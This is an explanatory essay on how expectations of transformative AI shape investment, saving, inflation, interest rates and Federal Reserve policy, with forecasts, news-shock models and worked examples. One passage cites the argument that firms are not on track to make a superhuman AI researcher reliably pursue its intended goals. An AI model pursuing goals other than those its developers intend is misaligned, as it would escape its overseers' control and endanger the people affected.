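# How the expectation of transformative AI changes the economy and society before it arrives

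## Transformative AI and how an expectation can change behavior today

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change economic growth, work or human survival at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It does not exist yet, but many people expect it, and some of them already invest, hire, save, study or vote with it in mind. An anticipation effect is a change in behavior caused by a belief about a future event rather than the event itself. For example, when people hear that a railway is coming to a town, land prices near the planned station rise before anyone lays track, even if the railway company goes bankrupt before construction starts.

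### What "transformative" means, and where AI stands

Some writers define transformative AI by its effects and others by its abilities. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes the researcher Holden Karnofsky, whose 2016 definition requires a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, but itself defines the term as a set of algorithms that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. In *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek likewise has in mind systems that master all human cognitive work, including tasks that do not exist yet. A machine's abilities may not produce the expected effects if customers, regulators or slow-moving firms still leave the work to people. The concern here is what people expect to happen to them, so the definition by effects is more useful.

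*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) compares the growth of world output per person before and after two earlier technological upheavals. Growth rose from 0.54% to 1.20% a year with the industrial technologies of 1870 to 1914, and to 2.50% with the digital technologies after 1970. If transformative AI doubled it again, growth would be about 5% a year for decades. This is a rough estimate, good only for the order of magnitude, because the comparison attributes the whole rise after 1970 to digital technologies, although other changes, such as China's catching up, also contributed.

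AI is already powerful in December 2026. By October it had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, had combined revenue at an annual rate of $100 billion by July. Yet workers used AI on only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and Todd finds no large effect on output or employment so far.

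National statistics support this, at least for the United States. Unemployment was 4.0% in November (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, but this is far from mass unemployment, and economists disagree over whether the weakness reflects too few jobs or too few people looking for one. Output per hour of work rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), which is close to the average since the 1940s. Total output grew faster, at an estimated annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). That is above the 3.1% average since 1947, but the rate was only 0.2% three quarters earlier.

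Some of that growth comes from building AI rather than using it. According to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026), the first estimate for the quarter showed business investment rising at an annual rate of 12.7%, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4%. Much of the equipment was imported, so the net addition to American output was smaller, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Building a data center is an anticipation effect if the firm is building for customers it hopes to have in 2030, but not if the customers are already waiting. The investment figures don't separate the two.

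### When people expect it

Forecasters rarely ask about transformative AI by name. They ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, and each defines it differently. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from AI experts and from superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction. It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, collects predictions from volunteers. The AI Futures Project, a group that models the speed of AI progress, published its latest dates in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and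 colleagues (2026) forecast when AI will be able to automate all white-collar work. Polls, such as one by the research firm Public First, cover the general public.

| Who, and when | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050 if it happens before 2100; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| Superforecasters, same survey | Same | Median 2047, on the same condition |
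| Metaculus, mid-to-late 2026 | First general AI system announced | November 2030; range March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows down |
| US public, Public First, undated | AI reaches human-level intelligence | 55% expect it by the end of the 2030s |

The central dates are two decades or more apart, partly because they refer to different events. A panel could take years to agree that AGI exists. The 2050 date is also conditional on the event happening this century, which the median expert considered 80% likely. For someone who held both views, AGI would not become more likely than not until the later 2050s.

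The same experts gave higher probabilities when asked about AI's impact. On average, they gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI will be a technology of the millennium, comparable in importance to agriculture, and another 11% chance that it will be comparable to the rise of humans. Those add up to 35%, while the median answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. A minority with high estimates may be raising the average without affecting the median, or some experts may expect a transformation without AGI by that definition. Either way, it is hard to speak of a single expert view.

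Forecasts also go out of date quickly. Todd notes that in December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve an open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Less than two years later, it had solved hundreds of important open problems. Over the past 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly somewhat too optimistic. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely because AI helps with the research. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model had put the probability of an AI-driven acceleration of this size below 4%. So the spring survey may well be out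 of date. But these errors were about what AI can do. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output and jobs by now.

Americans once saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2026, far earlier than experts expected, according to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*. More recently, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that very few people think expert-level or superhuman AI will never come, and 70% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) expected advances in AI to reduce the number of jobs.

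How people prepare for transformative AI may depend more on what they expect it to do than on when they expect it to arrive. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances by 2030 but annual growth of only 2.5%. When told to assume rapid progress, with AI ahead of people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the experts forecast growth of around 4% and a fall in labor force participation from 62% to 55% by 2050. On Metaculus, a much smaller group of 35 people forecast world growth of 7.4% five years after AGI. Karger and colleagues traced most of the experts' disagreement about the long run to what capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it to how soon it would arrive.

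### Five ways a belief changes behavior

Economists use the term "news shock" for information that changes people's expectations of future productivity while present productivity stays the same. A belief about future AI can change behavior through wealth, insurance, timing, rivalry and the outcome itself.

People who expect to be richer or poorer later tend to adjust their spending now. A worker who earns $50,000 a year and has 30 years left to work can expect to earn $1.5 million in all. If the worker comes to see a one-in-five chance that AI will end the job after ten years, expected lifetime earnings fall by $200,000, or 13%. A new car then looks less affordable, even though the paycheck hasn't changed. Owners of AI shares, by contrast, feel richer. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) attributes the strong rise in American consumption,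 3.8% at an annual rate, to stock market gains. That is an inference, since output figures do not record who spent the money or why.

Insurance is a separate motive for saving. A worker who faces a small chance of losing two thirds of lifetime earnings has reason to save more than one who is certain to lose 13%, even if the expected loss is the same. Economists call this precautionary saving. People can also insure themselves without saving, for instance by learning a trade that they think will be automated late.

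A belief can also lead people to act earlier or later than they otherwise would. A household that expects a higher income may borrow against it, and a firm may put off buying software that it expects to be obsolete in a year. Korinek advises his fellow economists to postpone some research until better AI tools exist. He also thinks they may have only a handful of projects left before machines write better papers, which is a reason to start the important ones now.

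Rivalry can push companies to act early when a prize goes to whoever is ahead. Two companies that want the last spare connection to a power grid, for example, would each prefer to wait and see whether demand for AI holds up. But a company that waits may find the connection gone, so both apply early. Each only needs to think that the other believes the forecast, even if it doubts the forecast itself, so a race can start on weaker evidence than a lone investor would accept.

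### Forecasts that change their own outcome

In the remaining channel, the belief changes the event it is about. The sociologist Robert Merton described one form of this in his 1948 essay "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". A false rumor that a sound bank is failing can make it fail, because depositors rush to withdraw their money and no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once. Expectations about AI can work in a similar way. Developers have found regular relations between the computing power they use and the performance they get, and Korinek notes that these relations help labs and their investors bet on ever larger training runs. Investors who expect better AI pay for the chips used to produce it. The analogy is only partial, because investment cannot produce a capability that the method is unable to deliver.

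A self-defeating forecast leads people to react in a way that prevents the predicted outcome. For example, a warning of a traffic jam may send enough drivers another way to keep the road clear. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can still be correct even when people's reactions to it change the outcome. If x is the published forecast and F(x) is the outcome after everyone has reacted, the forecast is correct when F(x) = x. At least one such x exists if the possible outcomes lie between fixed limits and F is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

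Take wheat, for example. The higher the price farmers expect, the more they plant and the lower the actual price turns out to be. Suppose that when farmers expect a price of x dollars, the actual price is 12 − x/2 dollars. If they expect $10, they get $7. If a forecaster foresees this and publishes $7, farmers plant less and the price is $8.50, so the forecast is wrong. An accurate forecast has to allow for the farmers' reaction, which is possible in this case because a published forecast of $8 leads to a price of $8.

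The continuity condition may fail for AI. Suppose that transformative AI would arrive in 2027 without interference, and that governments will halt development until 2035 if the published forecast is earlier than 2030, but otherwise do nothing. Publishing any date before 2030 would then delay AI until 2035, while publishing a later date would let it arrive in 2027, so no published date would be correct. Lifland and colleagues are in something like this position. They forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, good enough for a company to prefer it to the best human team, will probably arrive in 2027, and they publish the forecast to argue for a pause. They avoid the problem by making the forecast conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. If a pause follows and no such AI arrives in 2027, that will not show that they were wrong.

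### Anticipation, present use and pretext

The main difficulty with evidence is that the same act can have different causes. Suppose a company dismisses 200 support staff and mentions AI in the announcement. It may already have software that answers customers. It may expect to have such software within a year and prefer to cut staff early. Or it may be cutting staff because sales are down, and mention AI because that sounds better to shareholders. Only the second case is an anticipation effect, but outsiders may be unable to tell it from the other two.

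The possible causes of a staff cut attributed to AI differ in what the company would have done in other circumstances. If it would have made the cut with today's software and no hope of anything better, the cause is present use. If it would have kept the staff had it not expected better software, the cause is anticipation. If it would have made the cut in a world without AI, the explanation is a pretext. Real decisions can mix all three, and managers may not know the proportions themselves.

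Large data sets have the same problem. Karger and colleagues review work by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found a 13% relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it had no clear connection with whether a firm had adopted generative AI. This is evidence against current AI use as the cause, at least in Denmark. It does not establish that firms were anticipating more capable AI, because a general fall in demand for young staff would produce the same pattern. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need evidence of what employers believed when they made their decisions, which employment records do not contain. Layoffs that firms attribute to AI are therefore weak evidence until someone investigates the firms' reasons for them.

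### When a response destabilizes and when it prepares

A preparatory response is an anticipatory act that reduces losses if the forecast comes true and causes only tolerable losses if it does not. A destabilizing response adds to total losses, either because the forecast fails or because the act makes the expected change more harmful. Telling the two apart requires comparing losses with and without the act, both if the forecast is right and if it is wrong. These include losses to bystanders as well as to whoever acts.

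Suppose a utility builds a $1 billion power plant because it expects data centers to need the electricity. If the data centers come and there is no plant, shortages will cost households and businesses $3 billion. If the plant is built and the data centers don't come, the utility will sell the power to other customers and lose $200 million. In this case, building the plant is preparation. Building the same plant would be destabilizing if it were on a remote site with no line to other customers and financed with loans that the lender could not afford to lose. If the data centers then failed to appear, the whole $1 billion would be lost, and the lender would stop lending to sound businesses as well.

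Even a correct forecast does not settle whether an action counts as preparation. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, that is, to make it reliably pursue the goals they intend. If so, a power plant that lets a company train such a system a year sooner makes the expected change more dangerous, even if the plant is profitable. Someone who thinks the system would be safe would call the same plant preparation, so the classification can depend on a disagreement about AI safety rather than on facts about the plant.

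Building the power plant also displaces other construction. Rainey reports that home building in the United States fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter as data centers crowded it out, and Baker cites widespread reports of businesses unable to find construction workers. If the plant takes electricians away from housing, fewer homes get built whether or not the forecast comes true. How bearable the plant's financial costs are depends on who pays them. A contract that obliges the data center's owner to pay even if the forecast fails protects other customers' bills, provided the owner is still solvent.

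## Economic models of news about future productivity

A whole economy can build for demand that never comes, as a utility does when it builds a plant for data centers that never open. In the 1920s the English economist Arthur Pigou argued that mistakes of this kind cause booms and slumps. In *An Exploration into Pigou’s Theory of Cycles*, Beaudry and Portier (2003) explain that firms expecting strong demand build up capital to meet it. If the demand does not come, they cut investment, which is likely to cause a recession. The theory can explain a recession without any decline in technology, which makes it more believable than one that blames a temporary loss of productive knowledge. Beaudry and Portier note that very few commentators blamed the 2001 recession on worsening technology.

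### Why good news causes a slump in the simplest model

Pigou's idea sounds obvious, but it fails in the standard model of the economy. Suppose households learn today that productivity will rise permanently in five years. The model has one representative household, which does all the work and owns all the capital. Output Y depends on technology A, capital K and hours of work N, and the household either consumes it (C) or invests it (I):

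Y = A × K^(1/3) × N^(2/3), and Y = C + I

The news doesn't change productivity (A) or capital (K) today, because the better technology is five years off and capital takes time to build. But the household is now richer over its lifetime, so it wants more of everything it enjoys, including free time. Its wage hasn't changed, so it has no new reason to work, and it therefore consumes more and works less.

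Suppose the economy produced 100 units before the news, with 80 consumed and 20 invested. The household now consumes 82 units and cuts its hours by 1.5%, which lowers output to 99. That leaves 17 units for investment, a fall of 15%. A single household could borrow to pay for the extra consumption, but a closed economy has nobody to borrow from, so it has to invest less.

Beaudry and Portier fed this model false news of a 1% improvement in technology, and the result was the opposite of what Pigou's theory predicts. Output, hours and investment fell at the announcement, and all three jumped when people learned that the news was wrong. If households are more willing to shift consumption over time, investment can rise on good news, but then consumption falls. Beaudry and Portier prove that consumption and investment always move in opposite directions in this model, whatever the parameter values.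 If the only change to the model is a cost of installing new capital, investment and hours rise on good news, but consumption still falls.

In business cycles, output, consumption, investment and hours mostly rise and fall together. Economists call a model's failure to reproduce this pattern the comovement problem. The late 1990s fit the simple model poorly. *Can News about the Future Drive the Business Cycle?* (Jaimovich and Rebelo, 2009) reports that analysts' forecasts of long-run earnings growth at S&P 500 companies rose from roughly 11.5% a year in the mid-1990s to 17.7% in 2001. Between 1985 and 2004, these companies' investment had a correlation of 0.60 with the forecasts and −0.21 with their actual earnings. Analysts may have raised their forecasts partly because they saw companies investing, but the forecasts also tended to move a year ahead of investment.

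### Three assumptions that turn good news into a boom

Jaimovich and Rebelo fix the model by changing three assumptions. First, they make it costly to change the level of investment quickly. Firms know they will want to invest heavily once productivity rises. Waiting and then doubling their building work in one year would be expensive, so they begin early and build up gradually.

This would still leave less to consume unless output also rose. So firms in the model can also run their existing machines harder, which wears them out faster. Good news makes firms more willing to do this because investing more today lowers the cost of investing tomorrow, so a worn-out machine will be cheaper to replace. An extra hour of work produces more when the machines run harder, so wages rise.

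People will respond to the higher wage by working more only if it outweighs their wish for more free time. The remaining assumption is therefore that becoming richer has little immediate effect on how much people want to work. In the model, the burden of work grows with a benchmark X, which depends on current consumption and on its own past value:

X(today) = C^γ × X(last quarter)^(1−γ)

If γ is 1, the benchmark equals current consumption, and a household that feels richer finds work more burdensome at once. If γ is close to 0, the benchmark hardly moves at first. Jaimovich and Rebelo set γ at 0.001. When people in this economy learn that productivity will be 1% higher starting in two quarters, consumption, investment, output and hours all rise immediately.

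The result holds for any γ below 0.4 in the basic model. In a version with separate industries for consumption goods and capital goods, both industries expand on good news only if γ is below about 0.006. As evidence that wealth has little effect on how much people work, Jaimovich and Rebelo cite a study in which lottery prizes of $15,000 a year for 20 years did not change how much the winners worked. Someone who expects transformative AI to make everybody several times richer might react differently.

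The basic model also has the awkward implication that good news lowers share prices, because firms' existing capital becomes cheaper to replace. Jaimovich and Rebelo can reverse this by assuming that firms own something besides capital and labor, such as an effective organization, that becomes more valuable when productivity rises. According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, their simulations produced nine recessions between 1947 and 2004, compared with 14 in the data, and the simulated recessions were milder.

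### A boom built on false news

Beaudry and Portier's own solution is to treat building infrastructure and producing everyday goods as separate activities. People need both, and one is a poor substitute for the other. A restaurant meal, for example, takes food and a building. If people hear that food production will become more efficient, they expect to need more restaurants, so construction starts now. Builders give up free time to do the work, but nobody has to eat less, because the construction takes no workers away from food production.

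Suppose the improvement is due in the fourth period. During the first three, output, investment and consumption rise, as does employment in both industries. The price of infrastructure also rises, so those who built early profit. In the fourth period, people learn that nothing has improved. The price drops, new building is no longer profitable, and construction jobs disappear. Consumption falls somewhat later. The slump ends as the surplus infrastructure wears out and builders find work again. On this account, a surplus of AI chips should clear faster than a surplus of office buildings, because chips age faster.

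In such a slump, a tax break for investment would put builders back to work. But Beaudry and Portier argue that it would at best postpone the adjustment, because the economy already has too many buildings.

False news can also mislead people who know their own business perfectly. In Lorenzoni's *A Theory of Demand Shocks* (2009), each producer observes its own productivity but has only an unreliable public signal about everyone else's. If official statistics overstate productivity growth, a baker knows that the bakery hasn't improved but believes that the rest of the economy has, and so expects better sales and spends more. Other producers do the same, and output, employment and inflation rise temporarily. This is a noise shock, in which people mistake false information for real news. By contrast, Lorenzoni's 2006 working paper reports that a real productivity gain raises output only gradually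 and initially lowers employment and inflation. People don't yet realize how much the economy can produce, so they spend too little.

### Why a bust does not prove that people were irrational

Investors who use imperfect information as well as possible will sometimes be wrong together, so a crash does not prove that they were irrational. Beaudry and Portier estimated, from American data for 1959 to 1997, that signals about technology arrive a year ahead and are informative 82% of the time and random otherwise. The margin of error is wide, but taken at face value the estimate implies that about one in eight signals of future growth is false.

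Suppose the promised growth comes seven times in eight, and a developer earns $10 million if it comes and loses $30 million if it doesn't. The average gain is 7/8 × 10 − 1/8 × 30 = $5 million, so the developer is right to build every time. But one time in eight, all the developers who built on this reasoning lose money at once. Better information does not necessarily prevent this. People act more boldly on signals they have reason to trust, so in Beaudry and Portier's model recessions are most likely when signals are precise. In their simulations, output falls in 14% of half-years, compared with 19.5% in the data, and the average fall is 0.95%, compared with 1.1%. They had not fitted the model to these figures.

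A bust can be rational, but any particular one may not have been. Rational forecasters should err in both directions over time. Stock analysts in the late 1990s seem to have fallen short of this standard, since actual earnings grew by 11% a year between 1995 and 2000, far below the growth they came to forecast. Even a sensible bet can be destabilizing if bystanders bear the losses.

Investors could be right about how fast AI will improve and still be wrong about productivity. Suppose AI improves as fast as they expect, but firms outside the AI industry take ten years longer than investors assumed to profit from it. The apparent news about near-term productivity would then have been noise, and a slump could follow even while AI was improving rapidly.

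### How much of the business cycle comes from news

News can drive booms in the models, but economists dispute whether it usually does, because they can't observe news about productivity directly and have to infer it from other data. Beaudry and Portier (2004), in *Stock Prices, News and Economic Fluctuations*, used share prices. They identified changes in share prices that were unrelated to current total factor productivity (output relative to the capital and labor used to produce it), and found that the shock behind them was nearly the same as the shock behind long-run changes in productivity. After good news of this kind, consumption, investment and hours worked boomed a few years before productivity rose. They concluded that such news explains about 50% of business-cycle fluctuations. In *The "News" View of Economic Fluctuations* (2005), they found that share prices also change before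 productivity does in Japan and in the American industries that make equipment.

Barsky and Sims (2011), in *News Shocks and Business Cycles*, reached a very different conclusion. They used quarterly American data for 1960 to 2007 and a productivity measure that adjusts for firms working their staff and machines harder in good times. They defined the news shock as the one that leaves productivity unchanged today but best explains its movements over the next ten years. They tested the method on 2,000 artificial data sets from a model in which they knew the true news. The typical correlation between the recovered and true news was 0.81.

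In the real data, good news immediately raised consumption by about 0.2%, but output, hours and investment fell. The same happens in the simplest model, so Barsky and Sims see little need to change it. News explained between 10% and 40% of the variation in output over the business cycle, but it explained recessions poorly. In four of the six recessions they examined, output would have been rising if news had been the only influence on it.

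The two pairs of economists disagree partly because they identify different kinds of news. The news that Beaudry and Portier extract from share prices takes three to four years to raise productivity, while the news that Barsky and Sims identify starts to raise it soon after arriving. Barsky and Sims object that the slower kind leaves about a third of the movements in productivity unexplained, compared with less than 5% for their own, so it may reflect something other than technology. This is a fair objection to the 50% figure, but the slower kind may still be the better comparison for the many people who expect the main economic gains from AI to be years away.

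Barsky and Sims may undercount the recessions that follow disappointed hopes, because when people expect productivity to rise and it doesn't, the method counts the shortfall as a surprise change in productivity, not as news. *Pigouvian Cycles* (Faccini and Melosi, 2022) estimates a model in which most American recessions begin when people realize that productivity will fall short of their high expectations. This result is compatible with a small role for news as Barsky and Sims define it.

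Other methods have not settled the question. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe's *What's News in Business Cycles* (2012) estimated a complete model of the economy instead of looking for patterns with few assumptions. Barsky and Sims report that an early version of this work also found news about technology to be important, but they note that economists disagree on which complete model to estimate. Barsky, Basu and Lee's *Whither News Shocks?* (2014) found that the answer can change with the statistical specification. In some versions economic activity runs somewhat ahead of productivity, as in a boom driven by news, and in others the two move in step. A coherent theory and episodes such as the late 1990s therefore support the claim that expected AI gains can start a boom, but there is no settled estimate of how often or how strongly this happens.

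### Expected AI gains and inflation

In the models so far, people's expectations affect how much they produce and buy, and can also affect prices. *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (2024), by Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, treats AI as a permanent rise in productivity that is larger in industries more exposed to AI. When households and firms in the model did not expect the gains, inflation fell at first and rose moderately later, as incomes and demand caught up. When they expected the gains, inflation rose immediately.

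The effect on prices depends on whether demand rises before or after supply. An economy might be able to produce 100 units this year and 110 in five years. If people know this, they may try to buy 103 units now, for consumption or new equipment, and sellers will raise prices. If nobody knows, AI might lift capacity to 102 next year while people still plan to buy 100, and sellers will cut prices to sell the rest. Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation*, describe this as a race between demand and supply, in which AI raises inflation in the short to medium term if demand leads and lowers it if demand trails. They add that demand also depends on how quickly displaced workers find new jobs.

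In *News Shocks* (2009) and again in their later paper, however, Barsky and Sims found that inflation fell after good news about technology in historical American data. Many firms change their prices only occasionally, so they set them with future costs in mind. A firm that expects cheaper production next year has less reason to raise its price today. This lowers inflation while the extra demand raises it, and in the American data the first effect seems to have been stronger.

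The response to AI may still differ from Barsky and Sims' results, which describe the typical response to technological news over almost five decades. In their estimates investment fell when the news arrived, but in 2026 investment in AI equipment is rising fast, and data centers compete with other buyers for workers, electricity and memory chips. This demand pushes up prices whether the data centers serve present customers or expected ones, and would do so even if consumers had never heard of AI.

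A central bank that sees AI investment and prices rising together cannot tell from this alone whether the productivity gains will follow. False news about productivity raises inflation in Lorenzoni's model, and correct expectations also raise it in Aldasoro and colleagues' model.

### The argument at the Federal Reserve

This has become a practical question for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Before Kevin Warsh became its chairman in 2026, he argued that AI could become a powerful disinflationary force (Schmedders 2026, *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet*). If so, the economy could grow faster without more inflation, and the Fed might be able to lower interest rates.

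Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, has made the opposing case most fully. In February 2026 he said that loosening policy in response to expected productivity growth would be risky, according to Reuters' *Fed's Goolsbee* (2026). In May he argued that such expectations can be a reason to raise rates, because households and firms that expect higher incomes spend more now and may overheat the economy before the gains arrive. "The bigger the hype, the more rates would need to rise," he said, as Kitco News (2026) reported. Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) gives the example of an investor who buys a boat with gains from Nvidia shares.

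Economists at the Chicago Fed ran simulations to support the argument. In them, the same productivity growth can require opposite policies, depending on whether people expected it. The difference comes from the natural rate of interest, the rate at which people want to buy as much as the economy can produce. If people expect productivity to grow faster, they want to consume some of the gains early. This extra demand raises the natural rate, and a central bank that follows it raises its own rate. If the same growth comes as a surprise, nobody has moved spending forward. Costs and inflation fall as productivity rises, and the central bank can cut its rate.

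Both sides can cite the 1990s. In the middle of the decade Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, argued against raising rates because productivity was improving, although few people had noticed. Inflation stayed low, which supports Warsh's view. But by the end of the decade investment was booming and share prices had soared, and in 1999 the Fed did raise rates. Goolsbee argues that the AI boom resembles those later years, because so many people now talk about the coming gains. Greenspan also saw signs that productivity was already improving, whereas American productivity is still growing at close to its long-run average.

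Most of the other officials who have commented lean toward Goolsbee's diagnosis, at least for the near term. The president of the St. Louis Fed said it was risky to rely on future productivity to solve present inflation, but promised to reconsider if clear evidence of disinflation appeared (*How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of Monetary Policy Today?*). Fed governor Lisa Cook expected AI to keep pushing prices up for now and to provide modest relief within a few years (Irwin, 2026, *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*). In November, Fed vice chair Philip Jefferson said that the AI buildout was raising demand and inflation, and that productivity might ease prices only "in the future", without saying when (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

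Warsh has become more cautious too. In a speech on November 16, he warned that share prices could fall and unemployment could rise if the expected returns on AI investment fail to appear, which is close to Pigou's account of a slump. He did not mention inflation, although many of his colleagues blame data centers for some of it (Rugaber 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). Oil prices and tariffs were also pushing inflation up in August, when Warsh named it as the Fed's main concern (Fortune 2026). Goolsbee worries that an oil shock makes it harder to contain the inflation that comes from expected productivity gains, KELO reported in May.

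By mid-November, observers expected the Fed to raise its rate by a quarter of a percentage point, from a range of 3.75% to 4%, at its meeting on December 8 and 9. Whether this would count as preparation depends partly on when the productivity gains arrive. If the gains come late, higher rates now will have limited both inflation and overbuilding. If they come soon, the Fed will have held back some useful investment, but it can cut rates again. Higher rates also make mortgages more expensive, so families who own no shares in the AI boom may postpone buying a house. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) found that weaker housing investment was already offsetting the upward pressure on rates from data centers.

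## Models of saving and interest rates when people expect transformative AI

Expected gains from AI can push up interest rates because households spend some of the gains before they arrive, as Goolsbee argues. Firms that expect higher productivity also want to borrow more to invest. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr made both points in a 2026 speech, which Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) quote in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* Barr had already raised his estimate of long-run interest rates, but only modestly.

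*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) considers two possible outcomes of AI, world output growing by more than 30% a year and human extinction. In standard models, expecting either one would sharply raise long-term real interest rates, the returns on lending after inflation. This is because people want to keep their standard of living steady over time, which economists call consumption smoothing. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 2040 gains little by saving for 2040, and someone who expects to be dead by then gains nothing. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, which pushes rates up.

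### The formula and a worked example

Consider a household that lends $1 for a year at a real interest rate r. It gives up what the dollar would buy today and gets back 1 + r dollars. It values those later dollars a little less simply because they come later, by a yearly discount factor β, and it can only enjoy them if it survives, which has probability s. An extra dollar also matters less to people who have more. Economists often assume log utility, which means that a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. The household wants neither to lend more nor to borrow more when the dollar it gives up is worth as much to it as the dollars it expects back:

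1 = β × s × E[1/(1 + g)] × (1 + r)

Here g is the growth of the household's consumption over the year, and E[…] is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If all households are alike, they can't all be lenders, so the interest rate has to settle where the equation holds:

1 + r = 1 / (β × s × E[1/(1 + g)])

Let β be 0.99. If growth is certain to be 2% and there is no risk of extinction, 1 + r is 1.02/0.99, so the interest rate is about 3.0%. With a 10% chance of 30% growth and 2% growth otherwise, the average of 1/(1 + g) is 0.9/1.02 + 0.1/1.30 = 0.959, and the rate is about 5.3%. With 2% growth and a 1% risk of extinction, s is 0.99 and the rate is about 4.1%.

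| What people expect for the coming year | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 2% growth for certain | 3.0% |
| 10% chance of 30% growth, otherwise 2% | 5.3% |
| 4.8% growth for certain | 5.9% |
| 2% growth, with a 1% risk of extinction | 4.1% |
| 10% chance of 30% growth, 10% chance of a 20% fall, otherwise 2% | 2.4% |

A 10% chance of 30% growth gives average growth of 4.8%, but the interest rate is lower than if 4.8% growth were certain, because uncertainty leads to precautionary saving. The effect is stronger when people could also become poorer. Adding a 10% chance of a 20% fall in consumption leaves average growth at 2.6%, still above the original 2%, but the rate drops below its starting point. The risk of a disaster that left people alive but poor lowers the rate because savings would become more valuable, while the risk of extinction raises it because savings would become worthless.

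Log utility is only one possible assumption. Chow and colleagues give a more general version of the formula for growth that varies around an average:

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

Here ρ combines impatience with the risk of death, g is average growth and Var measures uncertainty about growth. The parameter σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years, and log utility corresponds to σ = 1. Economists usually set σ between 0.2 and 2. If ρ is 1%, growth of 30% with no uncertainty implies an interest rate of 31% when σ is 1, 16% when it is 2, and 151% when it is 0.2. The predicted direction of the change in interest rates therefore varies much less across models than its size.

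### Long-term rates

Most people who expect transformative AI don't expect it next year, so their expectation should mainly affect bonds that mature after the AI arrives. The effect is smaller than the 31% figure suggests. Suppose people see a 50% chance that in thirty years an extra dollar will be worth almost nothing to them, because they will be either immensely rich or dead. A thirty-year bond is then worth about half as much as it otherwise would be, which raises its annual interest rate from 3.0% to 5.4%. If the chance is 10%, the rate rises only to 3.4%.

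Chow and colleagues originally concluded from low long-term rates that either transformative AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years or markets were radically underestimating it. The calculation, however, suggests that low rates are good evidence that investors do not regard transformation as nearly certain, but only weak evidence against their giving it a 10% chance, because many other things can move a long-term rate by 0.4 percentage points.

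The argument also assumes that being richer makes an extra dollar less valuable. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that growth also brings better and entirely new goods. If AI leads to a $100,000 treatment that adds twenty healthy years of life, people may want to save for it even though they expect to be rich. Interest rates could then fall as AI approaches. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could remove the effect of growth on rates. A strong concern with status could also remove it, because if people care only about how much they have compared with others, growth that lifts everyone equally doesn't make anyone feel richer. Neither exception applies to the risk of extinction, which raises rates in all the models they review.

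### Evidence from growth forecasts

To test whether expected growth raises interest rates, Chow and colleagues collected professional forecasts of growth and inflation over the next ten years in 89 countries. Where possible, they took real interest rates directly from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. When forecasters raised their growth forecast by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, depending on the data and the period, and by 0.53 points on average.

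Andrews and Farboodi (2026) report in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that earlier studies mostly found a weak or negative relationship between real interest rates and growth. Many of those studies used short-term rates, which can give a misleading answer because a central bank that sets rates too high slows growth. Others estimated expected inflation from past inflation. In September 2023 that method would have given 3.7% for the United States, when professional forecasters expected 2.7%, so it would have understated the real rate by one percentage point. The newer data seem better suited to the question on both counts.

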